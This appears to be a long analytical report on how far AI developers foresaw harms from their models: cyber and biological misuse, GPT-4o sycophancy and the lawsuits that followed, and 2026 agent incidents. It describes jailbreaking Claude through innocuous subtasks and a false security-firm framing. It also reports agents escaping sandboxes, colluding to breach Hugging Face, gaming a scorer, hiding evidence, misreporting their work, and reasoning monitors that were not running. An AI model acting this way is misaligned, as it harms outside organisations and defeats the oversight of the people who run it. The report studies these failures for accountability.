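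The attackers chose the targets and built a framework that ran Claude Code with little supervision. They got past Claude's training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and telling Claude it worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then inspected the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. GPT-4's testers had named such errors as an obstacle to hacking in 2023, and by 2025 the errors were slowing attackers down but not stopping them.

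After the attack, Anthropic wrote that it had predicted further growth in AI models' cyber abilities, which had doubled in six months in tests, but that the speed and scale of the change stood out. Hindsight could have coloured that account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August, is better evidence of what the company foresaw. It described a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code. In its November announcement, Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation from such operations, in which people had still been closely involved. Anthropic had therefore described a close precedent shortly before it detected the espionage, but it apparently underestimated how soon attackers would hand over most of the work to AI.

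The method spread quickly, and in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, Anthropic wrote that every class of actor it had investigated now used it, from state services to lone individuals. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, then rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Its targets included more than 20 organisations. These cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

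### Biological misuse

Developers rated biological weapons a high risk before much harm had been recorded. The experts who tested GPT-4 found that it could shorten research on dangerous materials, sometimes by several hours, but that many of its answers were too vague, impractical or wrong to use. OpenAI noted that an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

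In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025). The concern was that a model could help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. A month later, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI had issued such a warning about ChatGPT Agent, which it was launching.

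Evidence about actual users came a year later, on July 25, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said high school biology students could follow. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in summer 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would hinder health researchers.

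OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, which the law didn't require it to do. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) asks whether it should have told them anyway. The OECD's monitor also logged the story in *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), with an AI-written summary. All these reports appear to go back to the same investigation, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

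The reported answers closely match OpenAI's warning that beginners could get usable help. But the reporting covers requests and answers, not an attack. The Decoder says it is still unclear whether chatbots create a new danger here or only make existing information easier to find.

The number of requests is also a poor guide to how seriously to take the risk. If 500 out of 500 million users asked for such help, that would be one in a million, too few to stand out in a ranking of misuse by frequency. But even one success could kill many people, so a developer could reasonably spend more on preventing it than on preventing all medical spam. OpenAI based its "high" rating on what the model could help someone do, so a low number of attempts doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

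Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas, including biological misuse. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, the company blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and tightened the safeguards on its latest models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that scientific researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The difference matters because much legitimate work on vaccines and diseases could also contribute to a weapon.

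### How far the developers had foreseen each misuse

The table scores these cases by the same strict rule as the invented company's harms, from level 1 (named) to level 5 (acted on).

| Misuse found | What the developer had done beforehand | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spam written with GPT-3 | Listed spam in 2019 | 1 |
| Racist role-play with GPT-3 | Listed abusive social media posts in 2019, a loose match | 0 or 1 |
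| Romance and recovery scams with ChatGPT | Mentioned text that exploits individuals; tested phishing emails | 1, or 3 if phishing counts as the same harm |
| Influence operations with ChatGPT | Tested GPT-4's propaganda and trained it to refuse some requests | 3 |
| Malware and phishing with ChatGPT | Tested GPT-4's hacking skills and trained it to refuse malicious requests | 3 |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Measured hacking skills, reported a similar crime, trained Claude to refuse | 3 |
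| Biological and poison instructions from ChatGPT | Tested for them, warned the public, strengthened safeguards | 3 |

Some of these scores are generous. The ChatGPT rows are based partly on a card for GPT-4, but most of the misuse came years later and probably involved newer models. The espionage row rests on Anthropic's statement that it ran its tests before the attack.

No case gets past level 3 (tested for), because the developers acted without first predicting how often the misuse would occur. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI measured how likely the model was to produce forbidden content when testers asked for it, but not how many users would ask. OpenAI also recruited expert forecasters for the release, but had them predict how the launch would affect the race between AI developers. Without a forecast for scams or hacking, the evidence that developers misjudged the frequency of misuse is mostly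 their own later statements that they were surprised.

### What threat reports leave out

Because companies choose which cases to publish, their threat reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says in its 2026 report that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical of misuse. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 alone, yet its public threat reports from February 2024 to October 2025 covered just over 40 networks. A network can contain many accounts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the reports cover only a small selection of cases. Nobody could use them to work out what share of all AI misuse is fraud, let alone what share of all recorded incidents.

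The headings are selective too. Anthropic's seven areas are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Medical spam would fit under scams, but there is no heading for racist role-play or for sexualised images of real people, such as those users made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

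Selective reporting gives less reason to doubt that the cases happened at all. OpenAI was monitoring for propaganda and malware when it found medical spam and racist role-play, so a company can discover misuse it wasn't looking for. Outsiders have also confirmed parts of several cases. The FBI issued a public warning about the fake law firms, and Microsoft published its own analysis of a technique that the Russian espionage group used to steal data from hotel guests.

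*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to showing a trend. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, the misuse that OpenAI had feared from Codex. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also can't show how common hacking is among Claude's users, because it covers only banned accounts.

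A refusal doesn't necessarily stop an operation either. In one case from OpenAI's 2026 report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI saw signs that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the same user later returned to have it edit status reports.

Developers could publish more of what they know. In 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its October 2025 report offers one such figure, an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. To calculate this ratio, OpenAI had to estimate how often people use ChatGPT for scams, but the report's summary doesn't include that estimate.

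## Sycophancy and emotional dependence: risks discussed but not tested

Chatbots can also harm people who aren't trying to misuse them. One risk is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. A sycophantic model may agree with a user's false belief or praise a reckless plan. A related risk, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is that people will come to depend on a model for company and comfort, and it may take the place of a lonely person's friends. OpenAI knew about both risks by April 2025, but it tested for neither before releasing a GPT-4o update so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

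### What OpenAI had written beforehand

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, discusses emotional reliance as one of the model's possible effects on society. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and OpenAI thought a human-like voice might lead people to treat the model as a person and trust it too much. Some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." These remarks seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to know what would happen over longer periods.

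The card also says that people who formed a relationship with the model might need less human company, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. A model that remembered details about its users and did tasks for them would be more appealing, but people could also become dependent on it. OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further. The discussion reaches level 2 (described) on the five-level scale because it includes no measurement of how many testers became attached or whether the attachment harmed them.

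OpenAI put much more effort into assessing the four risks in its safety framework: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. To test persuasion by voice, the company surveyed more than 3,800 Americans about their political preferences and surveyed them again a week later. In a similar study, it could have asked people whether they felt lonelier or saw their friends less after a week of talking to GPT-4o. But emotional reliance was not one of the four risks, so the framework set no level of reliance at which OpenAI would hold back a release.

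The card's health tests had a similar gap. OpenAI ran 22 evaluations of medical knowledge, and on one set of exam questions GPT-4o scored 89%, up from 78% for its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledged that these tests measured only clinical knowledge, not the model's usefulness in practice. A model that knows a drug's correct dose can still reassure a patient who has decided to stop taking it.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review of the failed update, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", but their work was not yet part of the company's pre-release checks. Outsiders can't verify what staff discussed, but the account is unflattering to OpenAI because it means the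 company can't claim that nobody had thought of the problem.

### How the April 2025 update got through

Between May 2024 and the review, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. To make an update, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answers using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

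For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Training will then unintentionally make the model more flattering.

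The new model then went through OpenAI's usual checks, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly "off", but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
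| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentioned no failures |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied on users' approval as evidence of a good answer. If people enjoy flattery, training on their ratings will produce a flattering model, which will then do well when other users rate it. The good result in the A/B test therefore provided very little independent confirmation.

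OpenAI weighed these favourable results against the unease of a few testers and went ahead with the launch. The update reached users on April 24 and 25. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

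OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also thanked those who had spoken up, although it had been monitoring early use itself.

OpenAI's foresight failed at level 3 (tested for). It had named sycophancy and discussed its risks, but it had no release test that measured it. So it had no measured rate for predicting how often the new model would flatter people, and no threshold for stopping the launch.

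The testers' unease is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that their comments were a sign of something important and that it was wrong to overrule them, but it wrote this after it knew the outcome. The decision would have been more reasonable than it now looks if testers had felt the same way about several earlier updates that turned out well, and much less reasonable if they rarely complained.

OpenAI also misjudged how people would use the model. It wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more over the previous year, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. As with spam from GPT-3, even a good test would not have measured how many people were asking the model whether to leave their partner or stop taking their medicine.

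### What the lawsuits allege

After OpenAI withdrew the update, the earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not remove the model from the consumer app until February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Many of the later lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, so the harm they allege cannot all be attributed to a few days in April 2025.

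The best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide at 16. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. He had started using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024, seven months before the update.

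OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company pointed out that its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. It also claimed that Adam told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The chat logs cited in the filing are sealed, so the public can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

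OpenAI listed Adam's "unforeseeable use" of the product among the possible causes of the harm. Defendants often list every available defence, so the company may not rely much on this one. It is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own review, where the company said it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide. OpenAI had plainly foreseen that suicidal people would talk to ChatGPT. It could more plausibly argue that it had not foreseen how such conversations might develop over several months.

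Other plaintiffs describe a similar decline. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes messages in which Zane Shamblin, 23, indicated that he was about to end his life, and ChatGPT praised him and said goodbye. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. In a July 2026 suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, whom he killed before taking his own life in August 2025. Lawyers argue that ChatGPT intensified his mental health crisis.

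The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, has the clearest timeline. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her from her full dose of an anti-seizure drug to zero in about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. A New York Times review of her chats, summarised in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She died about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention.

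In February 2026, a court in San Francisco took over the pretrial work for twelve of the suits, which raise similar questions about whether ChatGPT is a defective product (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight cases, of which five were wrongful-death claims and only two involved minors. By December 1, the coordinated suits had grown to 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in Focal News, a small local outlet.

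State governments have also sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more states on October 14. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are not independent investigations. In November, Oregon filed its own $2 billion suit (Konnath, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, 2026).

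In reply to the eight states, OpenAI said that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks and has extra safeguards for teenagers, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Some teenagers could still use it far more than that. If 99% used it for ten minutes a day and 1% for five hours, the average would be about 13 minutes.

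The main claims were still unproven in late 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Even with complete chat logs, researchers might not be able to tell whether ChatGPT caused a death. Roughly one person in 10,000 worldwide dies by suicide each year. At that rate, about 50,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The logs can show that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, which is strong evidence that the model behaved badly, but they can't show what the user would have done otherwise. To estimate how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, researchers would have to compare people who confide in chatbots with similarly vulnerable people who don't.

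### The tests that came afterwards

In its May 2025 review, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. Some updates would go to volunteers first. If OpenAI keeps these promises, sycophancy will become a reason to block a release rather than just a risk that staff discuss.

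Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) contains some of the most detailed published figures on how often Claude is sycophantic in real conversations. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of these, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life. Another model judged whether Claude had been willing to push back, stick to its position, keep its praise in proportion and speak frankly.

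Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A typical failure was agreeing that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story. Relationships accounted for 12% of the conversations and about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones. Anthropic decided to work on relationships first because they produced the most failures, although spirituality had the higher rate.

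Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects. Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. This is a harder test than a new conversation, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, whereas Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts earlier.

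Anthropic accepts that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the models. The grading was automatic, and staff checked only a small part by hand. The 9% measures the rate of bad behaviour rather than harm, since the transcripts don't show what people did next.

### Single replies and harm that builds over weeks

A test of single replies would probably have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update without a long study. The model was flattering enough for the problem to become clear within days, so graders comparing its answers with the previous version's would have had a good chance of noticing.

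Such a test could also have caught part of what Bowen Wan's parents allege. A tester could ask for a schedule to stop an epilepsy drug in 25 days and see whether the model provides one. It is harder to test for what allegedly came next, when she kept expressing doubts and the chatbot sometimes reassured her. Even if a model responded properly to a worried patient 98% of the time, a patient who raised her worries 158 times would have a 96% chance of getting at least one bad answer, assuming each reply were independent. But the replies aren't independent. A model that has already called a plan safe may keep defending it, and a patient who has heard this 50 times may stop looking for other advice.

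A conversation could do harm even if a grader would accept every reply in it. Discussing once whether life involves suffering is ordinary philosophy, but discussing it every day with a depressed person could do harm. Emotional dependence is an even clearer case, because it is a change in the person. A warm, sensible answer to a lonely user may deserve full marks on the first evening, but the same answer could contribute to dependence after three months in which the user has stopped seeing friends.

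Anthropic's method of continuing real conversations partly solves this, since it tests the model after things have started to go wrong. Developers could also have one model play a vulnerable user over hundreds of messages, then check whether the tested model's later answers are worse than its early ones. But a simulated user can't become dependent on a chatbot or lose friends over it. To measure dependence directly, researchers would have to follow real people for weeks or months and compare them with others who used a different version or no chatbot. They would also need to watch for signs of distress and stop the trial for anyone who seemed to be getting worse.

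Even a trial like that could miss rare harms. If a new model seriously harmed one user in 1,000, and half the participants in a trial the size of OpenAI's 3,800-person persuasion survey used it, about two of them would be harmed. Researchers could easily attribute two cases to chance, but the same rate among 500 million users would mean 500,000 people harmed.

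## Autonomous agents: risks seen in testing that reached outside systems

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software itself. It can do harm directly, for example by deleting files or breaking into another company's computers, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. Developers therefore test agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to keep a model away from the internet and the company's other systems. By the spring of 2026, models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had got around such restrictions. Between April and July, models from both companies broke into the systems of outside organisations while the companies were testing them.

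### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin", but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more capable model harder jobs, more access and less supervision, so its rare mistakes can do more damage.

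In the card's most striking example, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It didn't reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or Anthropic's internal systems. Since the model was told to escape, its success is evidence of ability, but posting the details unasked is evidence of misalignment.

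Other incidents happened during ordinary work. One early version published an employee's internal technical material against their wishes. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation and also stopped similar evaluations that other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It was fairly confident that the models had been using unacceptable means to try to finish the tasks people gave them, and had no hidden goals.

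Anthropic had looked for this kind of behaviour before giving staff wide access to the model on February 24, spending 24 hours on about a dozen sets of tests. The testers found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, while monitoring internal use. It explained that its automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, and that the short deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Some clues had also appeared in training, where the model got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut.

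Anthropic advised the outside partners who received the model not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse damage. The published card gave other developers a detailed description of a model leaving its sandbox and of tests failing to predict how it would behave in actual use.

### What OpenAI had seen by early July

OpenAI had a similar experience with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission,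 but six later record-setting entries cited it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its existing evaluations had not captured such failures. It suspended internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sessions and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

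Two findings in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 are also relevant to what happened in July. The model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it rarely did. In cybersecurity tests, it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR didn't consider its own measurements of the model's abilities robust.

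On June 26, METR (2026) noted that the incidents OpenAI had reported to it included a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions, as well as attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment. So less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began to take shape, there was a written record of agents breaking rules and trying to involve other agents, but it included nothing like the attack itself.

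### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model caused most of the damage, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less. OpenAI ran both without the full safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do.

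OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together the agents achieved things that none of them could have done alone. They handed out assignments, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others.

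OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got them. Their attack on Hugging Face seems to have been a by-product of trying to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators thought they wanted the test's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

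Some agents refused to join in. One recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had not trained its agents to be careful enough about whose instructions they accepted.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base, and they used other people's leaked passwords.

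The technical report also shows that OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity by agents then caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. It resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

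OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't known about the message board or understood its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had therefore already seen agents communicate without permission when the public first learned of such behavior in July.

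OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be too favourable, because it is for the monitoring system in use in August, which OpenAI had improved during the investigation with the incident in mind.

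The independent investigation leaves some gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover the events during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they described the agents as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the early warnings. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and thinks each investigation could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

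### The three organisations breached by Claude

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. They occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

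Anthropic asked Claude to break into fictional companies and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. This is the reverse of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested.

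The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it broke into a real company, took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

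The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic hadn't looked for these cases, they would probably never have appeared in a newspaper or an incident database.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were following instructions while relying on false information. This explains well how the attacks began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real, and for Mythos 5, which had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable. OpenAI judged its own case more harshly, calling it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

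Anthropic had studied whether a model could break out of a closed environment, and its April card described early versions of Mythos Preview getting around network restrictions. In these three cases, the models didn't need to break out because the environment wasn't closed, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked whether it was.

### Harm before a system card exists

These cases complicate any comparison of system cards with later harms, because several of the harms happened before a card was published. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's card. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to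 release, so it might never have had a card.

It makes more sense to look at everything the developer had written about any of its models before a harm began than to compare each model only with its own card. The narrower comparison would leave out the Hugging Face attack, one of the best-documented harms of the year.

A model can harm people outside the company even if they can't use it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was like an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers. A system card published at release can't warn these people, because the dangerous test is over by then. A developer would have to assess the risks of the test itself before starting it.

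California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but it doesn't specify what the reports must contain. Developers file the reports privately with a state office, where one adviser reviews them. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face attack apparently wouldn't count as a reportable incident under SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

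### Later disclosures and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

More cases came to light in the autumn. By early October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that OpenAI had asked to look up public data. They broke into the live systems and took records that weren't public. Another model, which lacked the funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

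On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said all large developers face such risks. OpenAI also agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other groups study its internal systems, though it can still withhold some material.

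One alleged incident involves the safeguards that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack. On September 20, an agent in a training run reportedly escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had said that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. It isn't clear whether this alert was among the most severe. If it was, OpenAI foresaw the problem and detected it quickly but was too slow to stop it.

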